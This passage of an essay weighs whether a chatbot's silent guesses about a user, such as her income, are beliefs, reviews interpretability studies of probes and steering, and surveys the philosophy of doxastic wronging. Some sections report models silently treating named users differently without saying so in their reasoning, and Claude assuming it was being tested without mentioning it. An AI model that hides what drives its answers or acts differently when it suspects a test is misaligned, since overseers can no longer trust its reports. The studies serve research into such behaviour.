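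The four conditions were meant for a general marker of truth, whereas a user model concerns particular traits of one person, and the conditions do not apply equally well to everything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies them to emotion-like states in models and finds that accuracy has no direct counterpart, because an emotion is not true or false. All four conditions make sense for an estimate of Dana's income, since the estimate can be true or false.

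User models do best on *use*. Steering LLaMa2Chat towards low status changed what it said about flights, and Holmov and colleagues could flip most of Llama's answers about a user by changing 128 numbers. This matters because a model may not use a state that researchers can decode. *Use and usability* (2026) argues similarly that if one brain area holds information in a readable format but does not pass it on, that information plays no part in producing behaviour and so may not count as a "representation". The demographic patterns that Robbani found in Mistral-7B come close to this, since they hardly affected its predictions of survey answers.

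The chatbot's estimate about Dana could be a belief even though it does not affect the reply she gets, since people hold many beliefs that make no difference to what they are doing now. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account, on which believing something means being *disposed* to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. A disposition can exist without showing itself, as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. If the estimate would lead the chatbot to suggest cheaper apartments tomorrow, it can count as a belief today. An estimate that would never affect any reply does not count, so the most thoroughly silent inferences have the weakest claim to be beliefs.

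The results on *accuracy* are mixed. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this condition to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts with beliefs about obvious things, such as whether there are chairs in the room, and leaves monetary policy for later. A trait the user has stated is the equivalent of the chairs. Probes usually read stated traits correctly, but in the earlier study by Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, a probe on Llama often got a stated gender wrong once the user had talked about hobbies associated with another gender. Guessing a user's income from a remark about shifts is more like the monetary policy question, so an error there would be only weak evidence against the model having beliefs about the user.

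Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking whether a state is reasonable given the evidence, instead of whether it is accurate, but decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test. Still, reasonableness is closer to what Dana would complain about if she were the surgeon. She would object that one remark about shifts does not justify the guess.

User models only partly pass the *coherence* test. If a model gives a 70% probability that Dana's income is low, it should not give a 60% probability that it is high when someone rephrases the question. Holmov and colleagues averaged over different wordings to allow for this kind of inconsistency, and when they steered one trait, answers about others often flipped. Some of those changes could be sensible, because learning that a person left school early is a reason to revise an estimate of their income. It is harder to see why changing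 the model's estimate of someone's gender should alter how much it thinks they trust AI.

How coherent a model's representations must be to count as beliefs is disputed. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tests how models represent true and false statements, finds little exact coherence, and recommends measuring how far a model departs from it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) argues that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs whose probabilities are not quite coherent. Humans are inconsistent too, so if belief required perfect coherence, neither humans nor models would have beliefs.

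*Uniformity* is the weakest point, since probes trained on stated traits did badly on ordinary conversations. But Herrmann and Levinstein describe this condition as pragmatic. It concerns whether people can find and read the state reliably, so better tools could change the result even if the model stayed the same.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, who wrote about how models represent grammar, holds that a state counts as a representation only if it can *misrepresent* its subject. Tree rings fail this condition, because if a forester gets a tree's age wrong, the mistake is the forester's. In the variant where Dana is a surgeon, a reading of "low income" might likewise be the probe's mistake and not the model's. Dana's complaint that the model misjudged her requires the state itself to be wrong, and replies that treat her as poor would be evidence of that. *Representation in large language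 models* (2025) rejects Harding's condition as a test of what counts as a representation, because it doesn't help explain anything there. Even if that is right, the condition still matters for Dana's complaint, because a model cannot misjudge her through a state that cannot be wrong.

### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

The four conditions start from something inside the model. According to *interpretationism*, a view associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, that is the wrong place to start. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) summarises the view roughly as the claim that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational.

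Dennett thought belief was more than an observer's interpretation. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) recounts his example of Martians who can predict everything humans do from physics, without ever thinking of humans as having beliefs. Dennett says these Martians would still miss something objective, because some patterns in human behaviour are visible only to someone who does think of humans that way. By the same reasoning, an engineer could know all 5,120 activations at a layer and still not know what the model believes about Dana.

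Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, based an experiment on this view. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. They asked 16 questions about each case, some requiring a probability and others a decision, such as whether to vote a player out.

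They then supposed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, stood behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed:

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). Each question has its own α and β, which stay the same for every case. β must be positive, so that a stronger belief never makes a "yes" less likely. Without these limits, the exercise would prove nothing, because a single number could in principle encode any pattern of answers. The researchers estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest.

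The most capable models' predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse and were more easily influenced by presentation. A bet that wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking when the event's probability is above one third, so "bet" and "act if the probability is above 33%" should lead to the same choices. Weaker models often bet only at higher probabilities. In the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, that difference had almost disappeared.

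Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful description of how highly capable models behave, but they accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. None of their cases concerned the user, though their method could easily be applied to one. Researchers could make copies of Dana's conversation, ask the model about a different topic in each, such as apartments, restaurants, loans or holiday budgets, and see whether a single number for her income predicted the answers.

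Choi and colleagues' revealed beliefs are a small-scale version of this, and their results for Llama were uneven. Its stories about users nearly always featured a woman, whatever its other answers implied, which a single assumed gender would not explain. Llama's 8-billion-parameter version is small, and the capable models did much better in Smolin and Wilder's tests, so a current leading chatbot might do better here too.

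Even then, the belief might not belong to the model as a whole. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and then state a probability. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which reasoning came before. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), which also adopts Dennett's approach, points out that changes in context easily alter a language model's beliefs, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. So a belief about Dana's income could exist in one run of her conversation but not in the next.

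On Dennett's view, an estimate that would affect the model's answers about rent or loans can be part of a belief about Dana even if she never asks about either. An estimate that would never affect anything the model does explains no behaviour, so there is little reason to call it a belief. The use condition leads to the same conclusion, although the two approaches have opposite starting points.

### Whoever keeps the text

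Suppose the activations for Dana's message pass none of these tests and merely carry information about her income. The model calculates them from the conversation, and *How High Is 0.6?* notes that no calculation can add information about a person that its input lacked. The information was therefore already in her words, so it is also in the company's chat log, the backup of that log, and any copy Dana keeps on her phone.

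Such information can remain even when nobody mentions the trait. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) examined summaries of hospital stays written by language models. The summaries rarely stated a patient's race, but a simple classifier based on word counts still predicted it better than chance, probably from illnesses, medications and social history. Any hospital that files such summaries holds that information about its patients, even if it has never looked for it.

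If merely holding the information wronged Dana, these archives would wrong her too, and so would a friend who kept her e-mails without reading them. Few people would accept that. Anyone who objects to the model in particular has to identify some way it differs from the archives, such as that it treats her as poor or is disposed to do so.

One real difference between a log and a set of activations is that the log does not supply the knowledge of jobs and pay needed to infer a low income from "swap some shifts." A language model has that knowledge from training and may turn a scattered hint into something that a simple probe can read. That makes the information easier to extract, but it doesn't show that the model believes it. Even if the model formed no estimate of Dana's income while answering her, she has little protection, because a company that has kept the conversation can ask a model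 to guess her income at any time.

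## Can such an inference have no effect on what the model says?

Dana's case assumes that a model can estimate her income and still give her the same reply anyone else would get. Models often use information about a user without mentioning it, so an unstated inference may still change the answer. Experiments suggest that a readable trait can leave a particular reply unchanged, but an estimate that would never change any reply is much harder to find.

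### Unstated but effective

Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether models treat users differently according to who they are, and whether the models mention it. They assembled 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the general public. Claude received each identity through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which includes the user's e-mail address in the model's input. For each of four tasks, they paired every identity with the same set of about 100 questions, whose answers should not have depended on who was asking.

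On average, Claude treated the well-known AI people slightly differently from the general public:

| Task | Measure | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an action in an ethical dilemma | Claude's confidence that it would really act that way | −1.4 percentage points |
| Looking at a very hard exam question | Claude's estimate of its chance of solving it | −1.5 percentage points |
| Grading a chatbot's answer | Grade out of 10 | −0.11 points |
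| Handling a request that might be harmful | Rate of outright refusal | About the same |

Some individuals produced much larger shifts. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in the dilemmas fell by 5 points, nearly eight times the standard deviation among ordinary users. Claude also treated her borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often than average, while its suspicion rose by 14 points for the linguist Emily Bender. The researchers stress that this is Claude's reaction to a name, not a measure of the people themselves. Celebrities from other fields hardly changed Claude's confidence, so fame alone does not explain the result.

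Claude sometimes wrote out reasoning before it answered. A second model searched summaries of that reasoning for any sign that Claude had noted the user's identity, and found one in only 0.84% of trials. The summaries may have left some mentions out. But when the researchers switched reasoning off, the average drop in confidence for well-known AI people was still 1.1 to 1.3 points, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 points with it on. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on written reasoning.

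The researchers then tested how 24 models from several companies responded to Askell and to a few invented users. Of these, 22 reported less confidence to her than to users with ordinary Gmail addresses, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. Older models mentioned the user more often in their reasoning. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%, though their answers still shifted.

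This is strong evidence of silent use but weaker evidence of silent guessing, because the researchers supplied the identity. In one version they gave only an e-mail address, so Claude had to connect it to a person it had information about, and the answers changed in the same direction. Even making that connection is easier than estimating an income from a remark about work shifts. Zhong and colleagues also dropped several tasks that showed no effect in small trials, and these tended to have clear-cut, objective answers. Listing flights to Hawaii is closer to those tasks than to an ethical dilemma, which makes Dana's unchanged reply more plausible.

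### Present before it shows

An inference can also be present for some time before it affects the output. The best example comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, whose natural language autoencoders pair a copy of the model that describes an activation in a few short passages, the verbaliser, with a copy that rebuilds the activation from them. Training rewards the pair for a close match, which the researchers score as follows:

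score = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

The trained versions scored 0.6 to 0.8, on a scale where always answering with the mean activation scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The passages are the only link between the two copies, so the score can rise only if the passages carry information about the activation. To keep the passages readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. Without that step, some early versions produced garbled text even as their scores rose.

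The score does not require the passages to be true. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. However, the researchers could check only claims about the text, because there is no record of what a model was assuming. The verbaliser is also a language model, so if it wrote "low-income user" about Dana, that could be its own inference from other information in the activation.

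This is why independent checks matter in the case of the early Claude Opus 4.6 that answered an English message in Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five such conversations they examined, each with a reply in a different language, the passages kept mentioning the language of the coming reply and hardly ever mentioned another foreign language. The researchers then found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated answers. Training on these could teach a model to predict a user's "real" language from very slight cues.

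The model's assumption about the user had no effect on the output until the reply began, and then it determined the language of the whole answer. So if an estimate has not affected a conversation so far, that is weak evidence that it will not affect the next reply.

The method also found assumptions that Claude never stated. The researchers applied it to 16 sets of test questions and looked for signs that Claude assumed it was being tested. In 10 of the sets, more than 5% of conversations showed such signs, and in seven of those 10 Claude never mentioned that it might be in a test. The rate in ordinary programming conversations was 4%. Assuming that one is being tested is close to assuming something about who the user is, but these rates do not show whether the assumption changed Claude's answers.

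### When users say who they are

A user whom a model has misjudged might expect to correct the mistake by stating the truth. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested this in their study of stereotypes, using simulated users who stated a trait before asking for advice. When the advice was about neutral topics such as bread or watching films, the models mostly retained what the user had said. The probe on Llama stayed more than 90% accurate throughout, while the probe on a third model, OLMo 2, fell to 67% accuracy for age.

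The results changed when users asked about things associated with a different group. For white users, non-binary users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe on Gemma predicted the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of these conversations and the group the user had stated in 24% to 39%. As with Chen and colleagues' reading probes, the researchers had first added a sentence that raised the question of which group the user belonged to.

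When users asked for things like stories or book recommendations, Gemma mentioned the stereotyped gender in an additional 8% to 26% of its answers. Llama's answers showed no consistent increase, even though its probe often got the user's stated gender wrong. Llama may therefore have inferred the wrong gender without this affecting its answers, at least for the five indirect requests about gender that the researchers tried. Or the probe may have been reacting to words about hobbies while Llama's assumption about the user never changed. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

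### Readable but unused

A trait can be readable from activations even if the rest of the model makes no use of it. In the earlier two-number example, Dana's activation was (3, 1) and the probe for low income had the weights 0.6 and 0.8. The next layer might combine the same two numbers with the weights 0.8 and −0.6:

0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.8

Adding five times the probe's direction changes the activation to (6, 5). The probe's score jumps from 2.6 to 7.6, but the next layer gets the same result as before:

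0.8 × 6 − 0.6 × 5 = 1.8

The layer's weights are at right angles to the probe's, so what the probe measures doesn't affect the layer's output. In a real model, the same would have to be true of every later calculation that uses these numbers. Otherwise some of the information affects later calculations, though the effect may be too small to change the reply.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* describes a 2026 experiment in which a small model learned to handle strings of nested brackets. Probes could read how deeply nested the model's current position was, how far apart brackets were in the nesting structure, and which open bracket came last. Removing the information about depth and distance had almost no effect on the model's performance, but blocking its access to the last open bracket ruined it, since only that bracket determines which one can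 close next. Models can also fail to use information they need. In one setting of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer from the final layer in 74% of the cases where the model had answered wrongly.

Activations can also affect a model's output when probes can read little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines models that count objects in pictures, where swapping such activations changed the count. So even if a probe found no trace of Dana's income, her income could still have influenced the reply.

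Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) report the most direct recent test in a language model in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Gemma-2-9B to judge factual statements deceptively, and studied a probe that reads from the model's activations whether a statement is true. To analyze the probe, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a program that breaks each activation down into a few patterns from a large learned set. They ranked the patterns by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and again by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 patterns were in the top 100 of both rankings.

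The researchers then removed patterns and counted how many answers flipped. Removing patterns that ranked high for both the probe and the model flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on the number removed. Removing patterns that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When the researchers chose the patterns on one half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the first two rates were closer, at 12% and 8.5%. Much of what the probe read therefore had only a small influence on the answers. The experiment concerned truth, and an estimate of a user's income might affect answers differently.

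There is evidence that a model can recognise a personal trait without relying on it in a judgement. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) used the same Gemma model, which could identify the race associated with a name about 95% of the time. Removing selected patterns from the model reduced its stereotyped links between professions and race or gender without making it worse at recognising names. The stereotyping must therefore have depended partly on something other than recognition.

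Fuentes and Mueller provide the closest parallel to Dana's case. They gave three models 111 résumés for an IT job and changed the names to suggest different genders and races. The models' internal expertise scores differed between the groups, but their hiring rates did not differ significantly. The scores could still matter, because in the smallest model, steering towards expertise raised the hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and steering away from it lowered the rate to 25%. The differences that the names produced may have been too small to change many decisions. In Llama, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so its decisions evidently depended more on other things. The résumés described job candidates, not users, but the result shows how a model's decisions can stay much the same despite a difference in an internal representation that is capable of changing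 them.

### Effects that wait for a question

The chatbot's estimate is a disposition if it would lead the chatbot to suggest cheaper apartments when Dana asked about renting. Similarly, a bank clerk might be ready to refuse a loan to anyone he thinks is poor. If he thinks Dana is poor but she only asks him to change a banknote, he serves her like anyone else. His opinion hasn't affected how he treated her, but it means she couldn't have got a loan from him.

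The clerk will probably still have his opinion next week. The chatbot's estimate is less durable, because the model calculates it from the current conversation. If Dana starts a new conversation and the chatbot has saved no notes about her, the model has no access to her remark about shifts. If she returns to the old one, the model will probably arrive at the same estimate from the same text. The disposition therefore belongs to the model together with that conversation. Saved notes would extend it to new conversations. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* that an assistant may never use a stored preference, but that when it does, outsiders can work out the preference from its choices.

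It would be too easy to say that an estimate has an effect whenever some possible question would reveal it. Dana could ask the chatbot to guess her income, and the estimate might well influence the guess. By that standard, hardly any estimate would be without effect. A more useful measure gives each possible question a weight according to how likely Dana is to ask it:

expected effect = Σ (probability of the question) × (change in the reply)

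If there is a 5% chance that Dana will ask about apartments, and the estimate would lower the suggested rents by $200, that question adds $10 to the estimate's expected effect. A bizarre prompt that would reverse a loan decision adds almost nothing if nobody is likely to write it, so that effect is too remote to worry about. On this measure, an estimate can matter a good deal even if it has no effect on the current reply to Dana.

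The estimate's effect on the reply is hard to measure because Dana's remark about shifts could also lower the suggested rents directly. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study of film recommendations. Their cues about race, gender and age also introduced topics, such as a particular holiday or game, and the experiment cannot separate the two influences. To isolate the estimate's effect, researchers would have to remove the estimate from the model's activations, leave Dana's words in place and compare the replies.

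### How common is Dana's case?

A reply that is the same word for word is a demanding condition for a chatbot that chooses words partly at random. Suppose that the income estimate changes only one word choice in a thousand. In a reply of 400 tokens, the chance of at least one change is:

1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33

Most such changes would be trivial, such as "also" instead of "too", though changing one word can affect the words after it. If "no effect" only requires that Dana receive the same information, her case is probably common, especially for short factual questions.

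The available figures support this only roughly. Yan and colleagues tested nine kinds of demographic cue on five models. The cues significantly changed the recommended films in 31 of the 45 combinations of cue and model, and had no significant effect in the other 14. Every message in those conversations contained a cue, and film recommendations depend heavily on taste. In their later study of real conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues found that even where groups differed significantly, the two groups furthest apart received different answers to fewer than one in 50 yes-or-no questions on average.

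That low figure does not mean that the models estimated these users' traits but did not use the estimates, because the probes in the same study did poorly and in many conversations there may have been little for them to detect. When an ordinary user gets the same answer as everyone else, the model may have formed no estimate, or its estimate may have made no difference.

Estimates that would never affect any likely reply are probably much rarer, since information about the writer helps a model predict text. The bracket experiment shows that unused by-products exist, but for the reasons given earlier, the case for calling them estimates is weak.

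None of these experiments measured how often Dana's case occurs. Measuring that would require taking real conversations, finding out what the model assumes about each user, removing only that assumption, and comparing the model's replies with and without it to the questions people are likely to ask next. Most experiments on users' traits have examined small open models, whose activations anyone can record. Zhong and colleagues tested leading commercial models but examined only their answers and written reasoning, so the results cannot show how much other information about those users was in the activations without changing an answer.

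## Can a belief wrong someone if it is never voiced or acted on?

Suppose a person, not a chatbot, had guessed Dana's income and then served her exactly like any other customer. Philosophers disagree about whether she would have a complaint. Some think people can wrong others simply by what they believe about them, which they call *doxastic wronging*. Basu and Schroeder (2018), in *Doxastic Wronging*, define it by three conditions: the wrong is against a particular person, it lies in the belief and not in anything the believer does before or after, and it depends on what the believer takes to be true of that person. They regard the idea as common sense, and point to a Christian prayer of confession that mentions sinning "in thought, word, and deed", though other philosophers often tell them they can't really mean it.

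### The spouse, the speaker and the guest

Their main example is a man who has struggled with alcohol for years and has been sober for eight months. He drinks nothing at a university reception, but the visiting speaker spills wine on his sleeve. When he gets home, his wife smells the wine, and he can see from her eyes that she thinks he has started drinking again.

Basu and Schroeder expect the man to feel wounded and to want an apology from the woman who suspects him, even though he can see how someone might reasonably reach her conclusion. If she apologised only for not looking into it more carefully, or only for letting her suspicion show, but went on believing it, he would find the apology hollow. They infer that his complaint is about the belief. They make a similar point about racism. Someone who apologises for crossing the street to avoid a Black passer-by, but still thinks the passer-by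 is dangerous, doesn't seem sincere.

This test is weaker than it looks. People generally distrust an apology from someone who still thinks the act was justified. If a man apologises for shouting at his neighbour over a missing bicycle but still believes the neighbour stole it, the belief spoils the apology whether or not it is itself a wrong. The husband also saw the belief in his wife's face, so his case doesn't show whether he would have a complaint if she had hidden it.

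Another standard case avoids that problem. A woman who studied philosophy twenty years ago goes to a prestigious conference and sees a young woman setting up a laptop at the lectern. She concludes that the young woman must be staff, because she thinks nobody would invite "just a girl" to give the main lecture. The young woman turns out to be the keynote speaker. The visitor hides her surprise, and the speaker never learns of the mistake.

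Enoch and Spectre discuss a third case, in which the only non-white guest at an expensive party is asked for a drink by another guest. Almost all the waiters are non-white. The example is based on an experience of the historian John Hope Franklin, the first Black member of the Cosmos Club in Washington. A woman there mistook him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. In *Wronging in Believing*, Crawford reports that people typically think a woman in this position wrongs him by what she believes, even if she never hands him the ticket for her coat or shows what she thinks.

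### How people figure in each other's thoughts

Basu (2021) argues in *A Tale of Two Doctrines* that relationships consist partly of what people think of each other. If so, a belief could matter even if nobody voices it. In *When Beliefs Wrong*, Schroeder (2018) gives the example of a wife who wrongly suspects her husband of infidelity. Even if she never confronts him, her suspicion plausibly damages the marriage.

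Berislav Marušić and Stephen White, in *How can beliefs wrong*, look for the wrong in the role one person plays in another's reasoning. They rely on the philosopher P. F. Strawson's distinction between the *participant* attitude, in which we treat others as people to reason with, thank or resent, and the *objective* attitude, in which we treat them as things to explain, predict or manage.

Marušić and White take their main example from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge finds her missing fiancé's ring in Ripley's room and shows it to the fiancé's father, who dismisses her suspicions as female intuition. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, who made the example well known, argues that the father's prejudice leads him to give Marge less credit than the evidence warrants. Marušić and White think the deeper wrong is that he refuses to reason with her, explaining her suspicion away when he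 should have answered it.

They contrast him with a snob, Alfred, who sees Betty's genuine Rolex and decides, against the evidence, that it is a fake because someone like her couldn't afford a real one. Alfred's contempt may be offensive, but they doubt that his belief about the watch wrongs Betty. His attitude would be no better if he realised the watch was real and was amazed that she owned it. This is close to Dana's case, since Alfred too is guessing what someone can afford. It suggests that a bad guess about money matters less than the attitude behind it.

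Crawford doubts that Strawson's distinction explains the club case. The woman who takes Franklin for an attendant might well resent him if he refused to help, and she would mind if he thought she was racist. So she regards him as a person, yet still seems to wrong him. The objective attitude can also be kind. A supervisor who attributes a student's harsh view of her own work to impostor syndrome is explaining her words instead of answering them, and this may help her. Marušić and White agree that the objective attitude is not always objectionable, so they need another way to tell which cases are objectionable.

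### Control, evidence and the bar for belief

The most familiar objection to Basu and Schroeder's view is that people don't control their beliefs. Someone who sees rain through the window cannot decide to believe that it is dry. Basu and Schroeder illustrate the objection with a tornado that flattens one house and spares the rest of the street. The owner may feel singled out, but the tornado has not wronged him, because it has no control over its path.

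Schroeder replies that people can't believe at will but can hold back from believing, and do so for reasons other than evidence. Someone with a peanut allergy wants more evidence than other people do before believing that a sandwich contains almond butter, although the allergy is not evidence about what is in the sandwich. *Can Beliefs Wrong?* (Basu 2018) summarises another reply, from the philosopher Kate Nolfi, that people can control what information they see, as teachers do when they remove names from exams before marking them, and can train their habits of thought over time. People do have this control, but they exercise it before the belief forms. A teacher who leaves the names on may wrong a student by that omission rather than by the belief that results.

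Another objection is that morality supplies the wrong kind of reason for belief. Even if I owe it to a friend not to think he lied, that duty has no bearing on whether he lied. One reply is that beliefs wrong people only when they are false or poorly supported. But then the lack of evidence already rules the belief out, and the moral duty adds nothing. Marušić and White call this the redundancy problem.

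They answer with the example of a partner who has broken your trust and now promises not to do it again. You could believe your partner, or you could study the record and put the chance at 60%. They hold that both are legitimate ways to form a view, because people may accept what others tell them unless they have a special reason for doubt. Believing your partner could therefore be morally better without going against the evidence. This answer works only where someone has said something to believe, so it doesn't cover the keynote speaker, who had told the visitor nothing about her role, or Dana, who never says what she earns.

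The objection from good evidence is harder to meet. Basu and Schroeder imagine that Daniel misses a lunch he promised to attend because his father is dying. His friend is disappointed, but Daniel has not wronged her, because he had an adequate justification. Similarly, someone whose evidence is good enough for knowledge seems adequately justified in believing, however much the belief hurts. Basu and Schroeder accept this, and conclude that a belief that wrongs someone must also lack sufficient evidence. They then have to explain why the wife's evidence is insufficient, when a stained sleeve and a long history of relapses are fairly strong evidence.

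Their explanation is *moral encroachment*, the view that what is morally at stake affects how much evidence a belief needs. Basu takes an illustration from the philosopher Richard Rudner. Before accepting that a drug with a lethal ingredient is safe, a scientist should demand much more evidence than before accepting that a machine stamps belt buckles properly. A simple formula shows how this could work:

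required probability = cost of being wrong / (cost of being wrong + benefit of being right)

If being wrong is as bad as being right is good, a belief needs a probability above 50%. If being wrong is nine times as bad, it needs a probability above 90%. Philosophers who accept moral encroachment need not accept this formula, but it shows how evidence strong enough to justify the wife in thinking her husband was biting his nails again could be too weak to justify her in thinking he was drinking again.

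Moral encroachment alone does not give the husband a complaint. As Enoch and Spectre point out, the wife does not owe a higher standard of evidence to him in particular. Strong enough evidence would also meet that standard.

### The case against doxastic wronging

Enoch and Spectre grant that the wife may owe her husband a hearing before she makes up her mind. They also grant that the party guest may owe it to non-white people to keep an open mind about who they are, and that his racist attitudes may wrong them. They deny only that a belief can wrong someone when nothing connected with the belief does.

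Enoch and Spectre pose a dilemma for anyone who defends doxastic wronging. The defender must accept either what they call the modest view, that the beliefs that wrong people are always unjustified as well, or what they call the ambitious view, that a belief can wrong someone even when the evidence fully supports it.

One objection to the modest view changes the wine story so that the wife doesn't conclude that her husband is drinking, but her confidence that he is rises from 10% to 80%. According to the objection, he would still have the same complaint, if perhaps a milder one. The same goes if she concludes only that he is *probably* drinking. A higher bar for belief can explain why she shouldn't believe it outright, but no such bar applies to degrees of confidence. If the evidence makes it 80% likely that he is drinking, she should be 80% confident that he is. The modest view therefore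 explains only one of several complaints that seem to be the same.

The ambitious view can cover all of them, but Enoch and Spectre raise three problems for it:

- **Conflict:** It allows what someone morally ought to believe to conflict with what the evidence requires. An umpire can face a conflict between morality and the rules of baseball, but those rules are only the rules of a game. Morality and evidence both seem to have real authority over what to believe, so it is unclear what could settle a conflict between them.
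- **Incoherence:** Someone who followed the view would have to think something like "The evidence shows that my friend behaved shamefully, but I refuse to believe it on moral grounds." It is doubtful that anyone can sincerely think that.
- **Self-defeat:** The philosopher Jennifer Saul has warned that accepting such conflicts could help people who unfairly attack political correctness. If she is right, the ambitious view implies a moral reason not to believe the ambitious view, even if it is true.

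Enoch and Spectre don't regard the first two points as conclusive. The third seems the weakest. A defender could say that the duty covers only beliefs about particular people, because a belief could wrong a person but not a theory.

They still have to explain why the cases are so convincing. For the party, their answer begins with ordinary standards of reasoning. Suppose that the building contains 40 non-white people, of whom 36 are waiters and 4 are guests. If someone picked one of them at random, the chance of getting a waiter would be 90%. But suppose that no guest wears a waiter's uniform, and that only one waiter in twenty is out of uniform. Then about 1.8 waiters and 4 guests have no uniform, and for a non-white person without one the chance of being a waiter is:

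1.8 / (1.8 + 4) ≈ 0.31

The guest would have reached the opposite conclusion if he had looked at the man's clothes. Franklin recalled that all the club's attendants wore uniforms. The guest mistakenly assumed that the man was typical, and he probably assumed this so quickly because of a racist attitude. The attitude is wrong, the reasoning is bad, and the result may humiliate a particular person. Enoch and Spectre think this is enough to make the belief itself look like a wrong.

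The wine case is harder for Enoch and Spectre because the husband cares what his wife believes. They argue that he would hardly be satisfied if she ignored the evidence out of loyalty. He wants her to look hard at it and see that he is sober. But the evidence suggests that he isn't, so he is wishing that the evidence were different, and his wife can't change the evidence. They compare this to attraction, since people care deeply whether others find them attractive, yet nobody wrongs them by failing to. Enoch and Spectre admit that the comparison is imperfect, because a lack of attraction doesn't call for an apology and the wife's mistaken belief may.

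Nomy Arpaly and Anna Brinkerhoff reach a similar conclusion about friendship. As Basu recounts, they imagine a pill that makes people think better of their friends than the evidence suggests, and argue that friendship does not require anyone to take it.

Quanbeck, in *Belief, Blame, and Inquiry*, answers the dilemma by denying that belief and high confidence raise the same complaint. Someone who believes that her husband is drinking treats the question as settled, while someone who is 80% confident may still be inquiring. Believing that a person has done wrong can also amount to blaming him, and Quanbeck holds that mere confidence cannot. High confidence does seem to wrong people in some examples, such as a man who is almost certain that every stranger he meets fits a stereotype. Quanbeck says that the confidence in these examples is greater than the evidence warrants, so the fault lies in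 the reasoning.

It seems better for the husband if his wife is still wondering, because he can still answer her. That gives him a reason to prefer her confidence to her belief, but he could reasonably object to both. Quanbeck's defence also fits the wine case much better than the other two. Taking someone for a waiter does not blame him for anything, and Quanbeck suggests only that parts of the account may extend to beliefs that rest on statistics.

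### Attention and inference

The wife might smell the wine and believe that her husband has been drinking before she has had time to consider it. Or she might notice the smell, ask herself whether he has been drinking, and decide that he has. If she wrongs him in both cases, then in the first she wrongs him by something she couldn't prevent. If she wrongs him only in the second, the wrong depends on what she did before she had the belief. Neither answer fits the claim that the belief alone wrongs him.

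This suggests that the wrong may lie in what she attends to. She might have the thought, remember how proud he was last month, and let it go. Or she might spend the evening watching how he walks and sniffing for wine on his breath. The second seems much worse, even if she never decides whether he has been drinking. Partners owe each other a certain kind of attention, and people control their attention more than their beliefs. This also explains why it matters whether his last relapse was last week or ten years ago, and why a woman whose husband is violent when drunk may watch him as closely as she likes.

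People also have limited control over their attention. In a well-known experiment, people told not to think of a white bear thought of one more than once a minute. But if the attention view is right, one person can wrong another entirely in private, though not by belief alone.

Crawford looks for the wrong in the inference behind the belief. She imagines that Agnes and Bert both take a Black club member for an attendant. Agnes does so because he is Black and most Black men at the club are attendants. Bert, who has never been in such a place, does so because the man is wearing a tuxedo and he thinks only attendants wear them. Their beliefs are identical, yet only Agnes seems to wrong the man, so the wrong can't depend solely on what she believes.

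Crawford's test comes from the moral theory of T. M. Scanlon, in which the central question is whether people can justify their conduct to one another. She applies it to belief in three steps:

1. State the rule behind the inference. Agnes's rule is that it is enough to know that a man here is Black and that most Black men here are attendants.
2. Ask what people in the man's position could object to if others generally followed that rule. Black members would find it harder to gain recognition as members, and the rule would reinforce stereotypes that expose them to mistreatment.
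3. Compare those objections with the objections to doing without the rule. Agnes would have to look around a little longer before making up her mind.

The man's objections are clearly stronger, so Agnes's belief wrongs him. Healey similarly explained why the uninvited nap is wrong by asking which general rules people may reject.

Crawford doesn't give a firm verdict on the wine case. A marriage depends on trust, and one stain is weak evidence against eight months of effort. But a wife who had to ignore such signs might not notice when her husband needed help. Crawford thinks the usual version of the story leaves out too much about what she has lived through.

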